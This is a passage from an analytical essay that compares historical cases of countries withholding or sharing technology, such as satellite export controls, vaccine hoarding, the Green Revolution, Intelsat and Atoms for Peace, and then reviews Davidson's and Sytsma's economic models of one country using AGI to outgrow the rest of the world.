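Mowry (2000), in *Common Ground*, counted contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. These contracts are so few that a handful of orders can change a year's figures a lot. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* uses periods of several years and shows a smaller fall, so it may be the better guide. The controls may not explain even that whole fall, since European companies were already competing for orders and might have won more of them anyway.

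Estimates of lost revenue vary even more. The Space Review put the loss at $2.5 billion to $6 billion from 1999 to the mid-2000s. An industry association that wanted looser rules estimated $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Space War's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012).

Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) reports that the State and Defense departments eventually concluded that commercial communications satellites could, under certain conditions, come off the munitions list without threatening national security. The government relaxed the rules in 2014, though not for exports to China. Merton says the American share has since recovered to about half of the market, but attributes this to policies that helped commercial space companies.

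### COVID-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccine case is different because the main problem was a shortage of doses. Rich countries ordered early and in bulk. By late 2020, countries with 14 percent of the world's population had reserved 51 percent of the available doses, according to an article in the medical journal BMJ cited by Gigafact. The Deccan Herald's *How rich countries got to the front of Covid-19 vaccine line* reported that low-income countries signed no large orders until January 2021, about eight months after the first American and British deals. By 30 March, low-income countries had administered only 0.1 percent of the doses given worldwide.

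Governments also restricted exports. In December 2020 President Trump ordered that Americans get US-made vaccines before other countries did. *"You Shall Not Pass" without a Jab* records that Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia. India had exported about 66 million doses to nearly 100 countries before it banned exports in mid-April 2021, when a severe wave of infections began there, according to *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Policies in Italy, India, and South Africa*. Many poorer countries had been counting on Indian supplies through COVAX, an international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines. Some bought Chinese or Russian vaccines, but many could do little but wait.

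A year after the first vaccination outside a trial, 68.8 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with 29.8 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 3.57 percent in low-income ones, according to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). The paper modelled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories and estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in that year. It estimated that another 156,900 deaths would have been prevented if every country in COVAX's programme for poorer countries had reached the programme's target of vaccinating 20 percent of people, or 599,300 if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of 40 percent.

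Meeting those targets would have taken extra doses. In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) instead estimated that 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021 if countries had shared the existing supply equally. Deaths would have fallen by 39 percent in low-income countries but risen by 22 percent in high-income countries, unless the high-income countries had lifted their restrictions more slowly. Moore and colleagues assumed that fewer infections would have meant fewer dangerous new variants, which is plausible but hard to measure. Both models also deal mainly with supply, but some countries had trouble delivering the doses they received or persuading people to take them.

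Keeping the doses thus saved lives in rich countries in the short run, but it may have been a bad bargain economically. According to *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19*, advanced economies averted $28 of their own economic losses for each dollar they spent on vaccinating people in poorer countries.

### Why some barriers lasted longer

A barrier might last longer if the knowledge needed to make the technology is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't easily write it down. It might also last longer if there are few suppliers, or if the other suppliers withhold the technology too.

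| Case | How hard was it to get the know-how? | Could others supply it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | Hard, unless a skilled worker emigrated | Not at first | Working copies in the US 21 years after the British patent |
| Atomic bomb (Britain) | Easier, because British scientists had worked on the first one | No willing supplier | British test in under six years |
| Computers (Soviet bloc) | Hard, and few Western engineers moved there | Mostly CoCom members | Still years behind in the 1980s |
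| Satellites | Easy for European companies | Yes, Europe | Satellites without US parts on the market in about three years |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Hard to acquire within a year | A few producers, several of which limited exports | 3.57% of people in low-income countries fully vaccinated after a year |

The satellite controls had none of the three advantages and quickly gave foreign competitors a selling point. CoCom had all three to some extent and lasted for more than four decades. This fits the idea, but the three advantages mostly occurred together, so five cases can't show which one mattered most. The excluded countries also differed greatly. European satellite makers had skilled engineers, money and customers, while Soviet factories struggled to use even the Western equipment they had. Differences in engineering skills, which Ding emphasizes, may therefore explain the results about as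 well as the design of the controls does.

Tacit knowledge helps a country withhold a technology only while the people with that knowledge stay. Slater memorized Arkwright's designs and took them across the Atlantic, and British physicists brought home what they had learned at Los Alamos. Galeev and Sastry think the Soviet Union suffered from having few people who brought in such knowledge. Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who defected, helped it make rare advances in computing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, warns that migrating experts could similarly undermine attempts to withhold knowledge of how to build frontier models.

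Software can spread without anyone migrating. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites strong encryption, which the United States once classed as a munition. Researchers published the methods and programmers shared the code, and the government had largely dropped its export controls by 2000. An AI model can spread the same way if people can download it, but not if it stays on its owner's servers.

Controls are harder to evade when allies take part, but allies also limit how strict the controls can be. The other CoCom members could supply the alternatives the Soviet Union most wanted to buy, so their cooperation mattered more than anything Washington could do alone. In return, they demanded shorter lists of controlled goods and more exceptions. When the United States imposed stricter rules than its allies, both under CoCom and after 1999, American companies lost sales to competitors in those countries.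 A country can lose even more by denying technology to its allies, because they can build a substitute and may keep using it after the restriction ends.

These cases can't show how often barriers fail, because the best-known ones are not a fair sample. Historians remember Slater and the quiet Soviet submarines, but a buyer who gave up on getting a machine may leave no record. The National Academies panel warned that the known cases of illegal transfer might not be representative. The leaked Soviet documents are unusually useful because they also cover what the Soviet Union wanted but did not get. From 1976 to 1980, its agencies reported fully meeting more than 3,500 requests for Western hardware and documents, about half of the total. They had reason to exaggerate, so the true share may have been lower.

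## When leading countries shared technology

Leading countries have also given technology away, often to strengthen an ally or to keep a country from siding with a rival. The best evidence of large gains comes from crop breeding. The evidence on industrial aid looked nearly as good until December 2026, when a leading economics journal retracted the best-known study of such aid.

### American training for Italian managers

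The Marshall Plan, which began in 1948, was an American aid programme to rebuild Western Europe. Much of the aid paid for food, fuel and machinery, but the United States also wanted European factories to adopt American methods. It paid for Italian managers to visit American companies and helped Italian firms get modern machines.

Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, reported that firms whose managers made the trip performed better for at least 15 years. Firms that received only machines also improved, but their gains levelled off. The comparison depended on an unexpected budget cut. Ansell (2026), in *Performing the Social Sciences*, explains that the cut had supposedly limited the programme to five provinces, so similar firms elsewhere applied and got nothing. If so, later differences in survival, sales and productivity probably came from the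 programme, because firms had no control over which provinces the cut spared.

The economist Davide Cantoni (2026), in a comment also titled *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, found no evidence that the programme was limited to certain provinces and could not locate the archival records on the participating firms. One of the five provinces, Monza, did not become a province until 2004. The programme did exist, but about 360 people took part, not 1,275, according to Il Post's *C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico* (2026).

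Retraction Watch's *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) reports that the journal began investigating in early 2025. Giorcelli sent it images of documents supposedly from the 1950s. A font specialist hired by the journal concluded that nine of the ten images contained text from the digital era, according to Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026). The journal retracted the paper on 1 December 2026. Giorcelli contests the retraction.

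Without the budget cut, the study has no comparison group, so it can't support even a smaller version of its result. Hundreds of other works cite it, and it is probably part of the reason many people believe that the effects of training last longer than those of machines.

An experiment in India provides better evidence that management training can work. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants and compared them with plants that got none. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. When the researchers returned years later, the treated plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still better managed than the comparison group. The sample was small, and the consultants spent months in each plant, so the result is weak evidence of what Italian managers could learn from a short trip.

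### Soviet factories in China

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build the "156 Projects", large industrial plants that included steelworks, power stations and machinery factories. Soviet engineers installed equipment and trained Chinese technicians and supervisors. Relations between the two governments then broke down, and the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in the summer of 1960.

The Sino-Soviet split left some Chinese plants with much more help than others. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed steel plants for more than four decades. Some had received Soviet machinery and training, and some only machinery. Others had fallen behind schedule, and China finished them alone with its own technology. If the delays were accidental, the plants China finished alone show roughly what would have happened to the others without Soviet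 help.

Giorcelli and Li report that the advantage from Soviet machinery faded in plants that got no training. Plants that also got training performed better for decades, upgraded their technology while China was largely closed to foreign trade, and exported more to Western countries once it opened. Related businesses also became more productive. In an earlier version of the paper, Giorcelli and Li credited Soviet technology with large and lasting effects and described know-how as an additional boost. By the 2022 draft of *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, they found that the effects of machinery alone were short-lived.

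The Chinese study would be useful evidence about what remains when an alliance ends, but it shares an author with the retracted Italian study. Cantoni's comment concerns only the Italian paper, in which Li had no part. Still, Il Post reports that other economists have begun to question more of Giorcelli's work. Until someone independent checks the plant records, it seems wise to treat the Chinese result as a plausible hypothesis. Even if the data are sound, the delays may not have been accidental, since officials could have rushed the plants they thought most promising.

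China's nuclear weapons programme also suggests that know-how can survive a split. The Soviet Union helped the programme until 1959. China then finished the work without its former partner, as Britain had after the McMahon Act, and tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over five years later. The Soviet Union had learned from foreigners a generation earlier. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* draws on records of more than 5,000 North American specialists who went to work in the Soviet region of Karelia between the wars.

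### High-yielding crops

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding crop varieties through developing countries from the 1960s onwards. Traditional wheat and rice plants tend to fall over if fertiliser makes their heads of grain too heavy. Breeders crossed them with dwarf varieties from East Asia to get short, stiff stalks that could hold more grain. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government ran a programme in Mexico that did much of the early work on wheat. The International Rice Research Institute, which the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up in the Philippines in 1960, released its first famous variety in 1966.

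These centres gave their seeds and breeding lines to other countries' researchers. India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. The Mexican wheat had red grain, but Indians preferred amber grain for flatbread, so Indian breeders selected amber varieties that suited local conditions.

The effect on incomes is hard to measure because governments that promoted the new seeds may also have built roads or run their economies better. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) addresses this problem by comparing how yields, incomes and populations changed in countries with different crops. Improved wheat and rice arrived in the mid-1960s, while improved varieties of some other crops, such as cassava, came much later. A country with land suited to wheat or rice could therefore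 benefit sooner than one that relied on cassava, whatever its government did.

The Green Revolution's new crop varieties raised yields by an estimated 44 percent between 1965 and 2010, with further gains as farmers moved land and labour to where they were more productive. By the same estimates, a ten-year delay would have left income per person in the developing world 17 percent lower in 2010 and its population 223 million larger. The total loss over 45 years would have been $83 trillion, about a year of world output. Better harvests can have such large effects in poor countries because most people there work on farms, and when fewer people can grow the same amount of food, the others can work in factories and services.

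An economy growing by 2 percent a year would lose about 18 percent of its income if all of its growth came ten years late. Gollin and colleagues attribute almost as large a loss to a delay in one group of agricultural technologies. An effect that large is possible, but its size is a reason to be careful with the exact number. Many of the countries best suited to wheat and rice are in Asia, where several economies also grew quickly for other reasons, and it is hard to remove all of that other growth from the comparison.

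Sub-Saharan Africa benefited later and less. Researchers first tried varieties from Asia and Latin America, which often grew badly in African conditions. Farmers there also relied more on crops that breeders had neglected. Results improved from the 1980s, after breeders had developed varieties for local soils, pests and climates. Being free to copy the early seeds made little difference where they didn't grow well. Even in Asia, farmers without irrigation or money for fertiliser benefited less.

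Generosity was only part of the motive. The American aid official William Gaud popularised the name "Green Revolution" in 1968 by contrasting it with a communist "red" one. India's need for American grain gave Washington leverage. In the mid-1960s President Johnson released food aid in small instalments, partly to make the Indian government invest more in farming. A shipment of grain lasts a few months, but farmers can replant wheat and rice from their own harvest, so the United States gave up some of this leverage by helping India grow more food. As with an open-weight AI model, nobody could take the seeds back once they had been shared.

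### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead of its allies in communications satellites and rockets. It could have simply sold them satellite services, but in 1964 it founded Intelsat with a group of mostly Western countries, which would jointly own a worldwide satellite network. The US government wanted a single system under American leadership before the Soviet Union or Europe could build another. It also needed partners because an international telephone call by satellite requires a ground station at both ends.

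Each member paid for a share of the system and got votes in proportion. The American share, held by a private company called Comsat, was 61 percent at the start. Western Europe had 30.5 percent, and Canada, Japan and Australia had the remaining 8.5 percent. Countries that joined later could take up to a combined 17 percent. The original members' shares would shrink proportionally, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83).

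Important decisions required the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others. As the largest member, the United States could block anything, but it had to persuade at least one or two partners before it could act. Comsat also managed the system, and American companies built the satellites, with some European subcontractors.

The other members disliked this arrangement but had good reason to accept it, because it was temporary. The 1964 agreement required them to negotiate permanent terms within a few years, and by then there were many more members. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, tied each country's share to how much it used the satellites and capped any member's vote on the governing board at 40 percent. It also created an assembly in which every government had one vote. Comsat gave up its management role by the end of the decade, and its share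 fell to roughly a quarter in the 1980s as other countries' use grew. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Developing countries gained a satellite service that none of them could have launched alone. Kenya's first ground station, at Longonot in the Rift Valley, opened in 1970 and gave the country a far better link to other continents than shortwave radio. But Kenya did not learn to build satellites, and its small share gave it little influence over the board.

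European governments wanted to build their own satellites and rockets as well as make calls through Intelsat. When France and West Germany needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellites in the early 1970s, the United States agreed on condition that the satellites would not compete commercially with Intelsat. It could set such terms because its partners owned shares in Intelsat but had no suitable launcher of their own. This helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

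### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers help other countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming. The programme became known as Atoms for Peace. Congress changed the law the following year to permit such help, and the United States then signed agreements with dozens of countries, supplied research reactors and fuel, and trained foreign scientists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote civilian uses of nuclear technology and inspect for military ones.

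American officials had several motives for sharing reactor technology. Secrecy had already failed to stop the Soviet Union and Britain from building nuclear bombs, and Moscow could win friends by offering its own reactors. A country that accepted American reactors would also accept American conditions.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made this kind of assistance part of a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear powers also promised to pursue disarmament in good faith under Article VI. Several researchers have since proposed a similar bargain for AI.

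Sharing civilian nuclear technology with India helped it build a nuclear explosive. Canada supplied a research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained at American nuclear facilities. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the agreement provided no effective inspections. In May 1974 India, which had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a device made with the reactor's plutonium and called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set common limits on what its members would sell.

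Political scientists disagree about whether India was an exception. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. The help gave them trained people and materials, which made a bomb look cheaper to build. But a government that already wants the option of a bomb has an extra reason to seek civilian help, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this.

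Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to get nuclear weapons. These programmes provide useful skills, but they also attract inspectors and make a country dependent on foreign fuel and parts, so it has more to lose if a secret weapons effort is discovered. This can be reconciled with Fuhrmann's finding, because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of assistance, including research reactors and training, while Miller looked at countries that were building or running power reactors. A research reactor of the right type can produce plutonium without making a country's electricity supply depend on foreign suppliers.

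South Korea fits Miller's argument well. It considered building nuclear weapons in the 1970s but backed down under American pressure. At the time, it needed American loans and technology for its power stations, as well as American military protection. It bought its first power reactor from an American company, learned to build its own, and in 2009 won a contract to build four in the United Arab Emirates.

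The treaty left open how much technology countries can claim in return for giving up weapons. Enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel have civilian uses, but they are also the hardest steps in making a bomb. Iran and many developing countries say Article IV covers enrichment. The United States and other suppliers have usually refused to sell the equipment and often asked buyers to give up the right to enrich, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009. Exporters can therefore decide among themselves what a country may buy, even if it keeps its promise not to build weapons.

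### What recipients could do afterwards

Most of these transfers let countries use a technology. Fewer gave them the ability to make it, and even fewer gave them a real say in decisions.

| Transfer | Use | Ability to produce | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet plants in China | Yes | Yes, probably more so where engineers got training | Little while Soviet help lasted, full control after 1960 |
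| High-yielding crops | Yes, but later in Africa | Yes, where countries had their own breeders | Over local varieties, but less over the research centres' budgets |
| Intelsat | Yes | Some in Europe, very little elsewhere | Little at first, much more from 1973 |
| Civilian nuclear technology | Yes, though many countries got only research reactors | In a few countries, such as India and South Korea | A voice in the IAEA, but not over suppliers' export rules |

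Without the two retracted or doubtful studies of industry, the case for training is weaker but still good. Indian wheat breeders, South Korean reactor engineers and Chinese bomb designers all later did things that their suppliers had not done for them. These cases can't show how much of the success came from the training, because the governments also spent heavily on their own education and research. The Indian textile experiment can isolate the effect of advice, but only in a small group of firms.

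The evidence that local adaptation matters is better, because the Green Revolution allows a comparison. Similar seeds did well in much of Asia but badly in much of Africa until breeders adapted them to local conditions. AI may need similar work, since the medical system used in Nigeria ordered too many tests. A country that can alter a model is better able to adapt it than one that can only send it requests.

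All the donors expected to benefit. For strategic reasons, they probably funded more help than they would have out of charity alone, but they could also withdraw it when their interests changed. The Soviet Union withdrew its help from China when their alliance failed, and nuclear exporters tightened their rules after India's nuclear test. Wheat breeders in India and trained engineers in China could keep working even if outside help ended. Intelsat's members were less independent because they needed the network to keep running, but their contract forced the strongest member to renegotiate. Partners can get such a term most easily early on, while the leading country still needs them to make its system work.

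## Economic models of one country pulling away

When leading countries shared technology in the past, they needed something from their partners, such as ground stations, markets or loyalty. A country with far better AI might grow so fast that it no longer needed partners. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow everyone else, but only by working hard to stop its technology from spreading. Sytsma simulated this kind of growth for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). In most of the simulations the leader keeps pulling ahead, although this result depends heavily on one number that nobody has measured.

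### Why a larger economy might grow faster

If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. Davidson considers what happens after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI and robots that can do all the mental and physical work people do. Today a country can spend its income on more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI, it could spend income on chips and robots that do the work of people, then use the extra output to buy still more of them. Growth might then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

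The essay uses a simple equation for this kind of growth:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. For example, suppose that the leader starts with an output of 60, everyone else has 40, and k is 0.0005:

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Others' output | Others' growth rate | Leader's share |
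|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

The other countries nearly triple their output in 33 years but end up with only 2 percent of the total. The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, always about 17 years behind. The same lag matters more as growth speeds up, just as adoption lags did more harm after the Industrial Revolution than before it.

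The equation gives infinite output shortly after year 33, so it can only describe a period before growth runs into physical limits. The leader's final share of world output depends heavily on when that happens. If each country's growth stopped accelerating once it reached 10 percent a year, and the leader got there first, the leader would end up with about five-sixths of world output. Davidson calculates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it, and thinks this is possible because factories and robots might eventually double in number within weeks.

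### Trade, suppliers and copying

In the example so far, the economies don't trade with each other. If countries trade freely, growth depends more on the size of the whole trading group. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and grow faster than the United States. A country or group of countries therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

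Davidson suggests a way for the United States to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. The ratio of US output to the rest of the world's is about 1 to 3. If that ratio also rose eightfold, to 8 to 3, the United States would produce a little over 70 percent of the total. The same increase would bring China to two-thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries, most of them before it had many factories. Britain also started with a very small share, whereas a country that already has 25 percent of world output can at most quadruple its share.

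The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. If these countries acted as one group, Germany and South Korea would be among those pulling ahead.

A leader that cut off trade would also lose its foreign suppliers. The United States could not quickly replace ASML's lithography machines. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. A leader whose economy was doubling every year or faster might soon recover. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten to cut off trade to get better terms. But the losses might be unequal, and a leader with 60 percent of world output would lose its majority if its own output fell by half and everyone else's by a fifth.

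Davidson is least sure about the effect of copying. Countries behind the frontier can adopt what the leader had to invent, which helped Japan and China grow quickly in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computation, made similar models much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the outputs of a model they rent, and engineers can take a robot apart to learn how it works.

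To stop production capacity from spreading abroad, a government would have to ban its own companies from making many profitable sales. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by selling to them. Davidson gives the example of American AI instructing workers in a German factory on how to build better robots. Even if American companies kept most of the profit, the robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. Germany would then have production capacity as well as the use of an AI model.

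Members of a group that outgrew the rest might also worry about being left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a group of countries together, but an ally might be less confident. South Korea, for example, could help the United States outgrow China and later be left behind by other members of the group.

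Davidson thinks the most likely version is a US-led group that extends its export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try it, since it could use obedient AI systems to control what companies sold abroad. The lead might not last, because followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. The leader could prevent this by first claiming most of the energy and materials in the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest would have an enormous advantage.

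### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied online that Davidson overestimates how much rivals would gain by copying the leader. People leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times as fast as today, a six-month lead would be worth about 50 years of progress at today's pace, and anything a rival copied would already be obsolete. Leaks would also be rarer, because AI systems would do the secret work and few people would know anything worth passing on. Kokotajlo thinks even a small country with a lead of years, and perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

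Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too. Their main disagreement was about which AI the followers would have. German engineers could copy much faster than people do now if they could rent a model nearly as good as the leader's, but not if one country or company kept the best AI to itself for months. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead might then be a very large advantage, but expected the burst of software progress to run out while the leader was still building its factories and robots, which would give others time to catch up.

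They also disagreed about suppliers. Davidson argued that ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could demand a large share of the profits because they could otherwise wait a few months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo expected the leader to get around them by hacking them, buying them or hiring away their staff. Nobody can test these predictions yet, but if Kokotajlo is right about speed, a country that lost access to frontier models would also lose its best means of copying everything else.

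Winter-Levy questioned whether a huge economy would let a country dominate others. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that the essay should have dealt with this, but replied that a country with such a large economic lead would probably develop the technology to disable other countries' nuclear forces eventually. Winter-Levy's point is little reassurance to Germany and South Korea, which have no nuclear weapons and rely on the United States for nuclear protection.

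### Sytsma's model

Davidson's equation has no term for copying, and Sytsma adds one. The RAND model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, each of which can be one country or several. AGI can do any job a person can do. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work it does) and hardware (how much AI they can run). Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year roughly as follows:

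change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − penalty if hardware is short

change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

The letters β, ρ and μ stand for three ways one advantage produces another. A bloc that uses AI more learns how to improve it (β), better AI gets more use (ρ), and a richer bloc buys more hardware (μ). If the leader lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants, it learns only from the AI it can run. The income gap depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines.

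Each of the three λ terms describes how one gap changes by itself. Sytsma always makes λz and λh negative, so gaps in deployment and hardware tend to close, but λx can be negative or positive. If it is negative, copying and the follower's own research shrink the technology gap. If it is positive, the leader's better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up. Much of the argument between Davidson and Kokotajlo is about whether λx would be positive or negative.

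The model measures gaps in logarithms, so when a gap doubles, the ratio between the blocs is squared. If nothing else affected the technology gap, a leader whose technology started out 1.65 times as good as the follower's would have the following lead:

| Years | λx = −0.14 | λx = +0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 times | 1.65 times |
| 5 | 1.28 times | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 1.13 times | 7.6 times |
| 15 | 1.06 times | almost 60 times |
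| 20 | 1.03 times | over 3,700 times |

Sytsma says the leader has a *decisive economic advantage* if these feedbacks keep widening its lead until the follower can't restore the balance. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends on the direction of change, not on the lead's current size. The term doesn't imply that the leader could or would coerce anyone.

A leader can have such an advantage even if λx is negative. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if β × ρ is larger than λx × λz. For example, if the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by about 20 percent a year on their own, λx × λz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the lead grows because the leader learns from use faster than its lead erodes. If both are 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the gaps close.

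When hardware is scarce, the leading country may be able to use its higher income to buy more of it. It can then run more AI, learn more from it and earn more to spend on hardware. A shortage therefore doesn't necessarily help the country behind it.

### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the right values for most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of three months to two years. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the rest.

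Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, 20 to 24 percent of runs converged, meaning the gaps tended to close. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income per person was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. If the blocs start out equally rich, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to open a gap that large. A longer head start made these extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged.

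In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold, and the leader ended only about 30 percent richer on average. Describing every run that did not converge as domination would therefore be misleading.

In 96 percent of the runs with a 100-fold gap, λx was positive. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. In the other 82 runs, where λx was not positive, spending on hardware drove the gap in 80 and learning from use drove it in two. Learning from use rarely produced an extreme gap by itself because the leader usually ran short of hardware as its use of AI grew.

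Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the growth of the leader's hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards, government purchasing rules and similar measures to limit how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20 in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

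| Policy | Strength | Prevented, if λx is positive | Prevented, if λx is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When λx was positive, strong denial that failed to prevent the 100-fold gap delayed it by only 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, but even then strong denial prevented only about a quarter of these gaps.

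The results are poor partly because Sytsma allowed only a small change. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can make λx negative only if the starting value was below 0.06, which is true of 12 percent of the positive values in the range. The percentages for a negative λx are also fairly uncertain because they come from only about 80 runs.

Few follower countries could carry out full-stack denial. The Netherlands might, because the leader needs ASML's machines, but Kenya supplies nothing comparable. The model gives most countries a reason to act early, but it is less clear about what they could do.

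### How much depends on one parameter

Sytsma drew λx from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. The technology gap reinforces itself when λx is positive, so 62.5 percent of runs, or about 2,500 of the 4,000, have a self-reinforcing gap by assumption. Of those, 1,942 (roughly 78 percent) reached a 100-fold income gap, compared with only 82 (about 5 percent) of the other 1,500 or so. Readers therefore can't infer from the simulations how likely an extreme gap is without a separate reason to think that λx is positive.

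The top of the range comes from combining estimates and guesses. Improvements in AI software double effective compute about every six months, and Sytsma supposes that automating AI research would quadruple that pace. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology in the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after others copy the rest. This gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. With different guesses, the top of the range could easily be several times smaller or larger.

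The model also applies this result incorrectly. The calculation estimates how much the gap would widen each year, but the model multiplies λx by the size of the gap, so its yearly widening matches the estimate only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model understates the effect of the assumed speed-up when the gap is smaller than that, and increasingly overstates it as the gap grows larger.

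Some of the other ranges favour convergence. Sytsma assumes that gaps in deployment shrink by at least 9 percent a year on their own, more than twice the historical average for a typical technology. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly. An appendix relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though gaps in deployment affect income less while people still do much of the work.

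The size of the extreme gaps is especially doubtful because λx stays constant throughout each run. A follower that is 50 times poorer has much more to copy than one that is 10 percent poorer, so catching up might get easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that adding this effect would make divergence less common and could replace endless divergence with a very large but limited gap.

For allies, the model's most important omission is probably trade, which Sytsma says could make the gaps larger or smaller. The two blocs don't trade goods or services, and neither can form a new alliance. The model therefore can't represent the German factory in Davidson's example, which pays for American AI and improves with it. Germany can only be in the leading bloc, where it shares the gains by assumption, or in the follower, where it falls behind. This makes the model more informative about two hostile blocs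 with very little trade between them, such as a US-led group and China, than about how a leader's allies would do.

### Whether AI progress is already compounding

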